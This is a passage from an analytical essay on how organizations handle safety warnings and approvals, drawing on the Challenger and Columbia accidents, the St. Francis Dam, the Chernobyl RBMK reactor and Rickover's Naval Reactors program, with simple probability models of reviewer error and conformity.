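Ham had attended the review that accepted the foam loss and had not questioned it. On 21 January, with Columbia in orbit, she wrote to the program manager, Ron Dittemore, that the reasoning had been "lousy" then and still was. She was due to help manage the next launch, about a month away, and NASA's rules would have delayed it if the foam had counted as a serious unsolved problem. Pictures of a damaged wing would have supported grounding that flight. Ham may not have thought about it in those terms, and the board said only that the schedule "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the strike. The board recommended that an independent authority control technical requirements and exceptions to them, and NASA has tried several forms of this since 2003.

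In 1986 the Shuttle program manager, Aldrich, had much less control, but Mulloy held the same combination of powers one level down. He was responsible for delivering boosters on time, and he imposed the constraint on the O-rings and also waived it. Aldrich told the Challenger commission that money for new joint tests went directly between Marshall and headquarters, and that he would have realized something was wrong if it had come through his office. More control might have helped him in 1986, but by 2003 the program office had that control and still missed the danger. This suggests that the number of managers matters less than whether the person who can grant an exception would also suffer from the delay caused by refusing it.

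### Normalization of deviance and its critics

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of the Challenger decision in *The Challenger Launch Decision*. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* notes that the book was published on the tenth anniversary of the disaster. Vaughan argued that over several years, engineers and managers had together come to accept a fault that the original design did not allow, a process she called the normalization of deviance. In her account, NASA's managers had neither broken the rules nor knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

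The standard for acceptable damage loosens in small steps. Engineers study an unexpected problem, such as an eroded O-ring, and find a reason to think the damage is tolerable. Managers formally accept the risk, the next flight returns safely, and that amount of damage comes to seem normal. When slightly worse damage appears, people compare it with what they already accepted instead of with the original design. By 1986 the booster project no longer classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so nobody logged it in the system that would have brought it to Aldrich's attention.

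Part of the mistake is statistical, because a run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. If every launch had a 4% chance of disaster, there would still be a 38% chance of 24 safe launches in a row (0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.38). If foam had a 1% chance of causing a disaster on each flight, there would be a 32% chance of 112 flights without one. Past success is even weaker evidence about a launch under new conditions, such as unprecedented cold.

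The Columbia board used Vaughan's idea to explain why managers came to see foam strikes as a maintenance problem. The board's support for her idea is not quite independent, because Vaughan helped write its chapter comparing the two accidents. But the evidence for this explanation is good. Before anyone had analyzed the strike, mission managers said it was no threat, and Ham's email shows that she saw the earlier reasoning was weak but did not conclude that Columbia was in danger.

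Some critics think Vaughan blames the managers too little. The sociologist Charles Perrow, in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, objected that she had emphasized culture at the expense of power. The teleconference supports him. Thiokol's engineers had lived with the same erosion for years, and Boisjoly had been willing to keep flying in normal weather, but they still recognized that this launch was different. Growing used to the risk can't be the whole explanation, because their company at first agreed with them and recommended against launching. After an important customer objected, four executives changed the recommendation without the engineers' consent.

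Other critics blame the way the engineers presented their data. Edward Tufte, a specialist in the visual display of information, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that Thiokol's charts left out the flights with no damage and never clearly plotted damage against temperature. NASA had recovered and inspected the boosters from 23 earlier flights. Seven of those flights had O-ring damage in the joints between segments, including all three flown below 61°F. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all three cold flights being among the seven would have been about 2%. The 61°F cutoff was chosen in hindsight, so the evidence was somewhat weaker than that. But it was still much stronger than a comparison of one cold flight with one warm one, which Mulloy and Hardy could easily dispute.

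In a 2002 article, Boisjoly, Wade Robison and two other colleagues replied that Tufte had confused air temperature with O-ring temperature and had blamed the engineers for not using data they didn't have that night. They were also right that nobody on the call could have misunderstood the recommendation. Hardy was appalled because he understood it. A better chart might have changed his mind, but under Thiokol's usual burden of proof the engineers could have stopped the launch without one, just by saying that they didn't know what would happen below 53°F.

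Normalization of deviance seems to best explain the years before each accident, including why Thiokol certified Challenger's boosters on 9 January 1986 without mentioning the O-rings. It doesn't explain the reversal on 27 January, or why Ham asked who wanted the pictures instead of why they wanted them. People with the power to demand proof made those choices. Other managers in the same culture could have chosen differently, and at least one, Lovingood, wanted to tell Aldrich.

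Poor presentation probably mattered more for Columbia than for Challenger. Thiokol's engineers began with a clear recommendation not to launch, while Columbia's engineers reported a reassuring conclusion along with their doubts. The board criticized their slides for playing down key assumptions and uncertainties. Even a manager who wanted to hear bad news could have left the meeting on 24 January thinking there wasn't any.

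## One judge or several: how approval rules change the errors

A warning that reaches the approver undistorted still has to be persuasive. The director may decide alone or need several reviewers to agree. Some projects let a step go ahead as soon as any one qualified person accepts it. The same reviewers make quite different mistakes under each rule.

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz examined how an organization's structure combines the errors of the people who judge its projects. They assumed that everyone sometimes rejects a good project and sometimes accepts a bad one. In what they called a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level accepts it. In a polyarchy, several people can each start a project without the others' consent, so another may still accept a project that one rejects.

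If each person accepts a given project with probability *a*, a two-level hierarchy accepts it with probability *a*² and a two-person polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − *a*)². The first probability is lower for both good and bad projects, so hierarchies reject more good projects and polyarchies accept more bad ones. Which does better depends on how many proposals are bad and how serious each kind of error is.

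A single-director project has many levels but isn't necessarily a hierarchy in this sense. If the director can approve a launch that everyone below opposes, the lower levels only advise, and the project has one judge. But the same organization works as a hierarchy for a request that any manager can block, such as the Columbia engineers' request for pictures.

In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, the political scientist C. F. Larry Heimann (1993) applied similar reasoning to NASA to ask how far the agency's organization explained the loss of Challenger. The paper built on Martin Landau's argument that duplication in public offices can be a safeguard and not just waste. It distinguishes acting when one shouldn't from failing to act when one should, because an extra reviewer may guard against one error and encourage the other. Two valves placed one after the other on a pipe stop the flow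 if either closes, while two placed side by side let water through if either opens. In the same way, a new safety office reduces mistaken launches only if a launch needs its consent. If managers can consult the new office instead of the old one, it gives them a second chance to get approval.

### Three reviewers and four rules

Suppose three reviewers independently judge each planned step. Each approves a safe step with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2.

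| Who must approve | False goes, as a share of unsafe steps | False holds, as a share of safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 10% |
| All three | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| At least two of the three | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Any one of the three | 48.8% | 0.1% |

If all three reviewers must approve, they pass only 0.8% of unsafe steps (0.2³ = 0.008) but reject 27.1% of safe ones (1 − 0.9³ = 0.271). If approval from any one reviewer is enough, 48.8% of unsafe steps pass (1 − 0.8³ = 0.488). Requiring approval from two of the three produces fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer does, so in this example three independent reviewers are better than one if the extra two are free.

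Whether to require two approvals or three depends on the stakes. If 10 of every 100 planned steps are unsafe, requiring all three approvals instead of two prevents about one more accident per 100 steps but causes about 22 more needless delays. Requiring three is therefore better if an accident is more than about 23 times as bad as a delay. An accident is surely that much worse when launching a crew, but surely not for most of the decisions a large project makes in a week.

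Reviews also take time. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) worked out how large a committee should be, and how much agreement it should require, when each evaluation has a cost. In principle, a large enough committee could make both errors as rare as desired. Edward Moore and Claude Shannon proved a similar theorem in engineering about building reliable systems from unreliable parts. But Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, points out that perfect reliability would require an infinite number of parts, and therefore an infinite cost.

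The written rule may also differ from the real one. A director who needs only one expert's signature, and can choose the expert after hearing all three opinions, is using the any-one rule. The file will show a single careful approval, but the rate of false goes will be 48.8%.

### When reviewers copy the director

These figures assume that the reviewers judge independently. Suppose instead that all three copy the director half the time and judge for themselves the other half, and that the director is as good a judge as any of them. The all-three rule then approves 10.4% of unsafe steps (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.008), thirteen times as many as before. It also stops 18.6% of safe ones. By coincidence, requiring approval from two of three independent reviewers would also let through 10.4% of unsafe steps, but it would stop far fewer safe ones.

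Increasing the number of reviewers from three to ten hardly makes the project safer. If they copy the director as often as before, the project still approves 10% of unsafe steps, because all ten copy the director on half the occasions. False holds double to about 38%, so the main effect of the extra reviewers is delay. Judging the project by the number of signatures on its approvals would therefore greatly overstate the gain in safety.

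Copying also makes approved steps look safer than they are. If 1 in 10 steps is unsafe, a step with three independent approvals has about a 1 in 800 chance of being unsafe. If signers copy each other half the time, the chance is about 1 in 70. A director who assumes the approvals are independent will therefore think an approved step is more than ten times safer than it is.

This arithmetic uses a favorable error rate for the director. A director under pressure to meet a deadline might approve 60% of unsafe steps instead of 20%. With the same amount of copying, the all-three rule would then approve about 30% of unsafe steps, which is worse than one independent reviewer alone.

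One easy way to reduce copying is to have reviewers write down their judgments before they learn what the director thinks. They also need separate evidence, because three people who read the same misleading briefing may all reach the same wrong answer without deferring to anybody.

How the project appoints its reviewers also matters. Sah and Stiglitz (1986) found in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* that the quality of managers varies more over time where appointments are centralized. A very capable person at the top improves many appointments at once, and a poor one can presumably make as many worse. A director who chooses all the reviewers thus makes their errors more alike, even if none of them tries to please the director.

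### Why reviewers agree, and when disagreement pays

Reviewers may agree with the boss out of fear, but economists have shown that ordinary performance pay alone can also make them agree. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, describes a firm that wants a worker to investigate something but can't easily tell whether the worker has tried. The firm can reward the worker for agreeing with a supervisor who has also formed an opinion, since a worker who has studied the problem is more likely than one who has guessed to match an informed supervisor. But the worker can also earn the reward by guessing what the supervisor thinks.

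Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure that a valve is faulty and 90% sure that the director believes it is sound. If her bonus depends on agreeing with the director, she has an incentive to report that the valve is sound, even if nobody has threatened her and the director sincerely wants her opinion.

Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay, accepting less effort in return for more honesty. The urge to conform also makes centralized decisions more likely, because it lowers the value of asking subordinates. This suggests paying safety reviewers a salary that doesn't depend on the director's opinion of their conclusions. But reviewers on a flat salary may not look hard enough to find hazards, even if they report honestly.

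Other economists think firms can avoid the trade-off. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that a suitable contract could make the worker in Prendergast's setting both work hard and report truthfully. So evaluation produces conformity only under some contracts. Few safety departments seem likely to write contracts this precise, though, and much of what a director can give or withhold, such as interesting work and a good reference, never appears in a contract.

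Reviewers may also come to believe what is convenient for them to say. Bénabou's *Groupthink* models people who can choose to ignore bad news because they dislike thinking about the future it implies. In the model, denial spreads when it harms others. If colleagues' carelessness makes a disaster more likely and a worker can't escape the result, the facts become more painful to face, so the worker has more reason to ignore them too. In a hierarchy, both realism and delusion spread from leaders to the people below them.

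*Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) examines whether a director is better off surrounded by like-minded people. Its model has a decision maker, who knows something about which project is best, and an implementer, who has to carry it out. Each also has a favorite project regardless of the facts. "Dissent" in the paper means this difference in preferences, whether or not anyone raises an objection.

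Suppose the decision maker likes project A. If the implementer likes it too, he will work hard on A whatever the evidence, so she can choose it even when the facts favor B. If he prefers B, he will work hard on A only if he believes the facts favor it. She knows this, so she has a reason to follow the facts, which makes her orders more believable. But he often has to work on a project he dislikes, and he puts in less effort when he does. Landier and colleagues found that dissent can still be worthwhile, particularly when information is useful and uncertainty is high. The result holds even if the decision maker has real authority over hiring.

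A novel reactor or spacecraft fits those conditions well. But in the model, the threat of half-hearted work disciplines the director, and half-hearted work on a reactor is itself a hazard. The model also assumes that the person in charge has better information, whereas in many safety disputes the engineer knows more than the director. It offers more support for having people near the top who don't share the director's enthusiasms than for any particular way of handling their objections.

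Company data offer some evidence for this. *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance* (2005), by the same three economists, counted top executives as independent if they had joined the firm before the current chief executive took the job. Firms with a smaller share of independent executives tended to be less profitable and to have more managerial slack. Struggling firms may replace more of their senior staff, which could produce the same pattern, and profit doesn't measure safety. Still, a board can easily apply the measure by asking how many of a project's reviewers owe their jobs to the director.

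### Checkers who rely on one another

Reviewers who never think about the director may still rely on each other. The political scientist Scott Sagan made this argument about guards at American nuclear facilities, after the attacks of September 2001 led many experts to call for more of them. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) gives three reasons why extra guards might reduce security. In common-mode error, a single cause defeats several safeguards together. In social shirking, each guard takes less care because the others are there. In overcompensation, people who feel well protected take bigger risks.

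Suppose each reviewer in the three-reviewer example shirks because two others will also look, and approves 40% of unsafe steps instead of 20%. All three together then approve 6.4% of unsafe steps, which is eight times the original 0.8% but still much better than the 20% that one careful judge approves. They do as badly as one careful judge only when each approves about 58%. Shirking alone therefore usually removes much of the benefit of extra reviewers without making the results worse than one careful judge's.

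Overcompensation is more dangerous when reviewers copy each other. Three independent reviewers cut false goes to a twenty-fifth of what one judge would allow, so the project could propose many more unsafe steps and still approve fewer of them. When reviewers copy half the time, they cut false goes only by about half. If managers who trust the review process then propose twice as many unsafe steps, the gain disappears. Mulloy made a similar mistake with hardware when he relied on a second O-ring before the Challenger launch, since the cold that stiffened the first ring could also stiffen the second.

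Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error. However, a simulation can only show what effects these mechanisms would have under its assumptions. Observation is needed to learn how much real safety reviewers relax when they gain colleagues.

### The St. Francis Dam

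William Mulholland had run the Los Angeles water system for many years when the city built the St. Francis Dam in 1925 and 1926. The concrete dam stood about 200 feet (60 m) high in a canyon some 35 miles from downtown. It collapsed in March 1928 and killed at least 432 people, according to *Who Designed the Ill-Fated St. Francis Dam?* (2017).

A coroner's jury heard evidence for about three weeks and gave its verdict two days later. SCVHistory's *Verdict of Coroner's Jury* reproduces the jury's conclusions that the rock beneath the dam was very poor, that the design didn't suit it, and that these defects caused the failure wholly or in part. The jury also found that the city had gone ahead without asking independent engineers and geologists to assess the design or the foundations.

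The jury held Mulholland and his bureau responsible for misjudging the rock and choosing the wrong type of dam. It blamed the commissioners above him, the legislatures of the city and state, and the public for a second error, letting so much depend on one engineer. The jury thought this error the more fundamental, and wrote that a great dam "should never be left to the sole judgment of one man". State law made the problem worse by exempting dams built by cities from state supervision. The jury found no evidence of a crime.

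Mulholland's working habits would have made review difficult. He often kept calculations and specifications only in his head, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). A second engineer would first have had to get him to write them down, and that written record is a benefit of outside review even when the reviewers find no problems.

Hours before the dam collapsed, its keeper reported a new leak with muddy water, which can mean that the flow is carrying away the ground beneath a dam. Mulholland inspected the leak with his associate, Harvey Van Norman, and did not think there was any danger. Both were experienced engineers, but Van Norman worked for Mulholland. Even if he agreed honestly, his agreement was weaker evidence that the dam was safe than an outside engineer's would have been.

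The jury went too far in saying that independent checking would "eliminate the effect of human error". Even the ideal reviewers in the example miss a few unsafe steps, and real engineers of the 1920s might have missed this one. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that J. David Rogers, an engineer who has studied the failure at length, thinks some of the danger signs are clearer in hindsight. Suppose each outside expert would independently have had a 70% chance of approving the site. Requiring three to agree would still have approved it about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), so review would have been well worth having but would not have guaranteed rejection. If the experts had shared the same mistaken ideas about the rock, review would have helped less.

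Although Mulholland accepted all the blame, saying that if there had been an error of human judgment, "I was the human", it remains unclear who designed the dam. The popular picture of him designing it alone may also be too simple. This doesn't weaken the jury's main point, which was about who had the power to approve the dam without a second opinion.

The jury wanted three independent groups of experts to judge the design, construction and operation of dams, according to the last page of its verdict, reproduced by Cougar News. If each group could refuse approval, this would be the all-three rule. After the disaster, California set up a state agency to assess dam safety and began to register professional engineers, according to Rogers in *The 1928 St. Francis Dam Failure*.

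### The RBMK reactor

Soviet nuclear power had many reviewers, but the RBMK, the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, still went into service with serious defects that several institutes learned about. An international advisory group at first largely accepted the Soviet explanation, which blamed the operators. The group put much more weight on the reactor's design in *The Chernobyl Accident* (International Atomic Energy Agency, 1992), which includes the findings of a Soviet commission led by the engineer Nikolai Shteynberg.

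One defect was that steam could speed up the chain reaction. More steam meant more heat, which made more steam. Another was in the control rods, which operators lowered to stop the reactor. Each rod had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a fully raised rod began to descend, its graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, and since graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reaction there briefly grew stronger. In certain conditions, pressing the emergency button could therefore increase the reactor's power. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

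In 1975 three state bodies, covering industrial safety, nuclear safety and public health, approved the safety report for the half of the plant that included the reactor that was later destroyed. Soviet rules required such a report to list every way in which the design broke the safety regulations. This report listed none, although the commission later found that the design breached at least nine articles of those regulations. Requiring three approvals added little protection because all three bodies read the same incomplete report. They weren't independent of the designers either. Until 1984 the nuclear safety body was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design.

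Warnings continued over the next nine years:

| Date | Warning or proposal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 1975 | An accident at Leningrad, the first RBMK plant, exposed weaknesses in the design | Officials blamed a manufacturing fault, and plant managers never learned the real causes |
| May 1976 | The Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific manager, wanted an additional and faster shutdown system | RBMK plants got one only after Chernobyl |
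| February 1977 | The chief designer proposed sending short absorber rods into the bottom of the core in an emergency | Most RBMK reactors, including Chernobyl's fourth, went without the change |
| Late 1983 | Startup tests at the Ignalina plant and at Chernobyl's fourth reactor revealed the rod effect | The chief designer promised changes and did not make them |
| December 1984 | A government council approved plans to bring older reactors partly into line with the rules | The plans ignored some of the features that mattered in 1986 |

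The warning about the rods even reached the director of Chernobyl. The chief designer's institute sent him and the heads of other RBMK plants a letter dated 2 February 1984. In the translation published by Forgotten Chernobyl, the letter describes the effect as "a known phenomenon" on which decisions had already been made. It says the effect had appeared when individual rods moved, but never when all of them dropped together. It also proposes several remedies, such as lengthening the joint between the absorber and the graphite, and limiting how many rods operators could withdraw completely. A plant director could easily have concluded from the letter that the experts were already dealing with the problem.

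The operators knew less. Their instructions required them to keep a minimum number of rods' worth of absorption in the core, but nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown depended on this limit. Anatoly Dyatlov, a deputy chief engineer at the plant, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff thought the limit was there to help them control how power was spread through the core. Dyatlov had an interest in defending the staff, but the Soviet commission came to the same conclusion.

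It is hard to find anyone who could have ordered a repair. The chief designer's institute had the clearest opportunity, since it had drawn up the changes. The Ministry for Intermediate Sized Machinery, which was responsible for the designs the plants used, could presumably have insisted on them. The Ministry of Power, which operated Chernobyl, could have demanded an investigation. According to the commission, the plant's managers could make no crucial decision without clearance from the chief designer, the scientific manager, the general designer of the plant and the regulator. If the managers disagreed, their only other option was to stop operating, in a system that rewarded them for producing electricity.

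So the Soviet system did require everyone's approval, but for repairs. If each of the four would approve a good repair with probability 0.9, about a third of good repairs would be blocked. If each is so busy or so confident in the existing design that the probability is only 0.5, about 94% would be blocked (1 − 0.5⁴). Requiring many approvals makes it more likely that whatever happens without a decision will happen. Without a decision, a spacecraft awaiting launch usually stays on the ground, while the reactor at a working power station keeps running.

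Mulholland's case and this one therefore went wrong in nearly opposite ways. In Los Angeles, one man could decide too much. The Soviet commission complained that everyone involved in nuclear power was responsible only for his own part of the job, and that nobody was responsible for the safety of the whole plant. A single director with authority over design and operation might have got the rods changed in 1984. But that director might also have shared the widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never arise, in which case one person, rather than several, would have failed to act on the warnings.

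The rods may not have been the only cause of the explosion. The advisory group thought their effect was probably decisive but could not be certain what started the power surge. It still criticized the operators, especially for changing the test procedure on the spot. But technical difficulty doesn't seem to explain the delay in fixing the design, since the authorities announced the main safety measures for the remaining RBMK reactors less than six weeks after the accident.

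A permanent change to a reactor should need more than one reviewer's approval, even when it is meant to improve safety, because a badly designed precaution can create a new hazard. According to the commission, the 1984 proposal to limit fully withdrawn rods would have allowed operators to run the reactor with the equivalent of only three to five rods in the core, when the existing rules required fifteen. One reviewer's approval should be enough to shut the reactor down while the reviewers argue, because the worst likely result is an unnecessary shutdown.

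## A powerful director who demanded disagreement: the US Naval Reactors program

Naval Reactors is the strongest counterexample to the idea that concentrated authority silences safety objections. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the program for almost 34 years, and it has not had a reactor accident under him or any of his successors. He expected his engineers to argue with him and made them put their disagreements in writing.

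Much of the public detail about how this works comes from NASA, which began a benchmarking exchange with the Navy in August 2002 to find practices to copy. NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002), on the Navy's submarine safety program, came out four weeks before Columbia's last launch. NASA (2003), a study of Naval Reactors, followed in July. NASA's team learned about the program in a few meetings with its staff, and a senior Naval Reactors official signed the report to confirm that the description was accurate. The study therefore describes the rules well but is less reliable on what happened to junior engineers who objected and were overruled.

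### The director's post

Besides the powers listed in Executive Order 12344, the director holds high rank in two departments. Frank Bowman, the director from 1996 to 2004, told Congress after the Columbia accident that the director is both a four-star admiral in the Navy and a deputy administrator in the Department of Energy (Bowman 2003, *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science*). He had told the Senate in 2000 that the director can go directly to the Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy (Bowman 2000, *Statement of Admiral Frank L. Bowman*), so a director who gets no hearing in one department can try the other.

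The director's eight-year term is the longest chartered term of any military post. It matters for safety because an admiral who wants a ship at sea next month can't easily remove a director who wants to keep it in the shipyard. The term would equally protect a director who ignored warnings.

### From an engineer to the admiral

Twenty-five section heads at headquarters reported directly to the director in 2003, generally with no more than two levels of engineers below them. A warning therefore had to pass through only about two managers to reach the director, which raises its chance of getting there from 41% to 64% under the earlier calculation.

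The director also heard from people outside headquarters. The heads of his field offices at the shipyards and laboratories and the heads of the main contractors wrote to him every two weeks and spoke to him privately at least as often. Captains of nuclear-powered ships wrote to him every three months, or every month during maintenance.

These letters gave people a reason to report their own problems. A shipyard manager who kept quiet about a bad weld had to assume that the local representative or the ship's captain might write about it first. The heads of the field offices came from headquarters and often returned to its top jobs, so finding fault with a shipyard was unlikely to harm their careers. SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* reports Bowman's claim that he learned of all safety issues as they happened, with no layers of management filtering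 them. With so many informants, a problem could stay hidden from the director only if several people kept quiet.

The program had a set procedure for handling disagreements. If an engineer at one of its two laboratories wanted to change how a valve worked, for example, the laboratory had to make its recommendation without first asking headquarters to agree. If a colleague disagreed, the recommendation had to include the colleague's view and the reasons for not following it. Disagreements about reactor safety also had to go to the head of the laboratory.

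At headquarters, the engineer responsible for the valve writes a reply and circulates it to the sections it affects. A pink copy goes to the director, who can put the letter on hold. Each reviewer has to be satisfied with the whole reply, including the parts outside their specialty. If they can't agree, whoever objects writes a dissent. The director then hears both sides and either decides or orders more work. Contractors who receive the final reply are still supposed to speak up if they think it is technically wrong.

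The laboratories have to make up their minds first, so they can't simply copy the director. In the earlier example, such copying made three reviewers thirteen times as likely to approve an unsafe step. The main contractors also earned a fixed fee with no bonuses, much like the flat pay Prendergast recommended for getting honest opinions. But a laboratory with only one customer still has good reason to please that customer.

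Making dissent a duty probably helps too. Rodney Rocha never sent his angry email about the Columbia pictures, but at Naval Reactors, writing down an unresolved objection would have been part of his job. Rickover thought writing exposed weaknesses that people miss in conversation, and he wanted his staff to be able to argue the opposing case as forcefully as their own. According to NASA, Bowman said he was uncomfortable if he heard no differing opinions on an important decision. Engineers might satisfy such a director with harmless disagreements, but managers also had a duty to examine a proposal critically when everyone supported it.

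A director needs technical knowledge to judge a dissent. In *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*, his testimony after the Three Mile Island accident, Rickover (1979) rejected the belief that someone with a management degree could run any program. He made good engineers into managers. By 2003 even the director of public communications had technical training, and new headquarters engineers spent six months at a reactor school. Staff also studied other organizations' failures. In May 2003 the program gave its seminar on the Challenger accident for the 143rd time.

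None of this gave anyone a veto over the director. The reactor safety section was one reviewer among equals, and a dispute about safety went to him like any other. Tests of new reactors had a stricter rule. The group overseeing them had one member each from the shipyard, the program's local office, the ship's crew and the lead laboratory, and its decisions had to be unanimous. People monitoring a test could stop it whenever it looked unsafe. The stricter rule suited tests because a mistake around a running reactor could do harm at once, while design disputes usually left time to consult the director.

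### Rickover's case for one responsible person

Rickover believed that sharing responsibility destroyed it. If one official handles research, another construction and a third repairs, each can blame the others when something fails. He compared this to Thomas Nast's cartoon of the Tweed Ring, in which corrupt New York politicians stand in a circle, each pointing at his neighbor. He told Congress that unless you could "point your finger at the one person who is responsible", nobody had ever really been responsible.

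The RBMK reactor's history supports Rickover's argument, since several institutes knew about its dangerous control rods and none took charge of fixing them. But his argument leaves room for a second person whose only power is to say no, just as a surgeon is responsible for an operation that the anesthetist can call off. Rickover accepted some outside checking, and told Congress that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission independently reviewed the safety of his ships. The commission licenses civilian reactors, but not naval ones.

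He also saw a danger in personal responsibility. He said people who have spent a lot of time on a project become possessive about it and hope things will work out despite evidence to the contrary. His remedy was for the person in charge to set an example by stopping work and rebuilding equipment, whatever the cost and delay.

Rickover said he had done so several times. He had also often been pressed to reduce radiation shielding. He calculated that removing 100 tons of it would make a typical submarine only 2% lighter but increase the crew's exposure to ten times the current level, and he refused. A safety adviser without his power could have made the same calculation and lost the argument. This is the best argument for giving one person control of both the design and its safety, provided the person cares enough about safety.

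### What the safety record measures

By mid-2003, American naval reactors had run for more than 5,400 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year) and had driven ships 128 million miles without a reactor accident. Roughly 100 reactors have been in service since then, so the total should now be about 7,500 reactor-years.

That is an excellent record, but accidents are so rare that it proves less than it seems to. If the true rate were one accident in 2,500 reactor-years, the Navy would still have had a 5% chance of no accidents. In civilian nuclear power, the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima wrecked five reactors in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one in 4,000. At that rate, the Navy would have had about a 15% chance of a clean record (e^−1.875 ≈ 0.15). Naval reactors are probably safer than civilian ones, but the absence of accidents alone can't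 establish that.

Smaller events are more informative because there are more of them. The total radiation dose to Rickover's ship crews and shipyard workers in 1978 was about a quarter of its 1966 peak, although the number of nuclear-powered ships had nearly doubled. In 1991 the General Accounting Office reviewed over 1,700 of the 12,000 incident reports from the program's land-based reactors. It found that the events were typically insignificant, such as blown fuses and loose wires, and that staff had reviewed them thoroughly. Staff who report loose wires are probably not hiding many larger problems, though the auditors could read only what staff had written down.

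Nobody has counted how often the program blocked something that was safe. Rickover said he had reviewed many proposals for smaller, lighter and cheaper reactors, and that all of them would have been unsafe and unsatisfactory for warships. Some may have been better than he thought, but the Navy never built them, so their safety is unknown.

### Conditions that other projects may lack

Rickover could be harsh. Elmo Zumwalt, who later became head of the Navy, recalled in his memoir *On Watch* that Rickover kept sending him out of a job interview because he disliked Zumwalt's answers. Senior officers criticized the interviews for years. Rickover defended them as a way to find out whether a candidate could safely run a reactor at sea under trying conditions.

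In the simple model of speaking up, this treatment increases the personal penalty *C*. That penalty may have mattered less at Naval Reactors because the engineers also saw Rickover act on objections, which increases *p*. He also chose people who could stand up to him. But the program's own accounts come mostly from people who stayed, so they may underestimate how many others kept quiet or left.

Letting the director settle every dispute is also a problem when the director is the hazard. Naval Reactors directors personally supervise the first sea trials of new propulsion plants. In July 1981 the submarine La Jolla briefly lost control of its depth during a test that Rickover, then 81, was directing. Navy officials blamed him, and the incident helped end his career. In 1985 the Navy censured him for accepting gifts from General Dynamics, which had built the submarine.

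The technology also suits this kind of management. Naval reactors have wide safety margins and give their operators time to respond and consult the director, while failures on the Shuttle can quickly turn into disasters, as NASA acknowledged. By 2003 the program had also had half a century to refine its designs, but the technology was not mature when Rickover began, and he had to develop the standards himself. He was also partly responsible for narrowing the technology, since he tried a reactor cooled with liquid sodium in the submarine Seawolf and then replaced it with a water-cooled one.

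Finally, Rickover's customer could wait. A submarine that leaves the shipyard six months late is expensive, but the Navy has others. The program had no commercial rival, and the Navy paid its main contractors' costs. By his account, Congress had fully supported him for more than thirty years, though the Navy's support had been less consistent. In the terms of the brake example, the cost *H* of a false hold was fairly low. A company that might lose its customers during a six-month delay would find Rickover's example much harder to follow.

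### Thresher and SUBSAFE

Rickover's authority covered the propulsion plant but not the rest of the submarine. On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher, recently out of an overhaul, sank during a deep dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. A naval inquiry concluded that a pipe joint in the engine room had probably failed, and that seawater had damaged electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. Without its reactor the submarine could not drive itself to the surface, and ice probably blocked the compressed air that should have emptied its ballast tanks. Bruce Rule, a former Navy acoustics analyst, later argued from sound recordings that an electrical failure had stopped the reactor before any major flooding.

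On either account, the loss of Thresher doesn't count against Naval Reactors' record of zero reactor accidents, because a reactor shutdown is not an accident. But the loss of power may have doomed the crew, and Naval Reactors later changed its procedures so that crews could restart a reactor faster. That record therefore leaves out one way a reactor can contribute to deaths at sea.

By the Navy's account, the shipyard used ultrasound during the overhaul to test 145 of the submarine's about 3,000 brazed pipe joints, on the understanding that the testing would not delay the ship. It found that 14% were below standard. The submarine went to sea despite this result, which implied more than 400 bad joints if the untested ones were similar.

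Within months the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a program that certifies submarines against flooding. It covers the parts that keep the sea out and those that let the crew recover if water gets in. Shipyards have to keep records, such as test results and evidence of what parts are made of, showing that critical parts meet the requirements. A missing record counts against the submarine, so the people who want it to dive have to prove that it is safe.

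SUBSAFE also divides authority that Naval Reactors keeps together. The managers who buy and overhaul submarines do not control the technical requirements. Sullivan (2003), who headed the Navy's ship design office, told Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* that his office controlled them. A third office checked that the shipyards had complied.

Sixteen American submarines sank outside combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then the Navy has lost one, Scorpion, in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE certified. The comparison is a little unfair because many of the earlier losses involved primitive submarines, but the Navy still lost three between 1945 and 1963. At that rate it would have lost about ten more by now. This is better statistical evidence than exists for Naval Reactors, because losses under SUBSAFE can be compared with losses before it, although submarines also improved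 in other ways over the same decades.

The same submarines therefore depend on one safety program that concentrates authority and another that divides it, and both have done well. Their shared practices may matter more than this difference. Both programs set requirements that people can meet, and allow very few exceptions. NASA contrasted this with its own practice of setting requirements that worked more like goals, often knowing it could not meet them. An engineer who objects that a submarine doesn't meet a requirement has a stronger case if managers don't routinely waive that requirement.

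### After Rickover

The Reagan administration made Rickover retire in January 1982, when he had just turned 82. He had never had an eight-year term, and had stayed past the normal retirement age for almost two decades through repeated two-year extensions, with powerful support in Congress. The executive order gave later directors legal authority that didn't depend on having so much political support.

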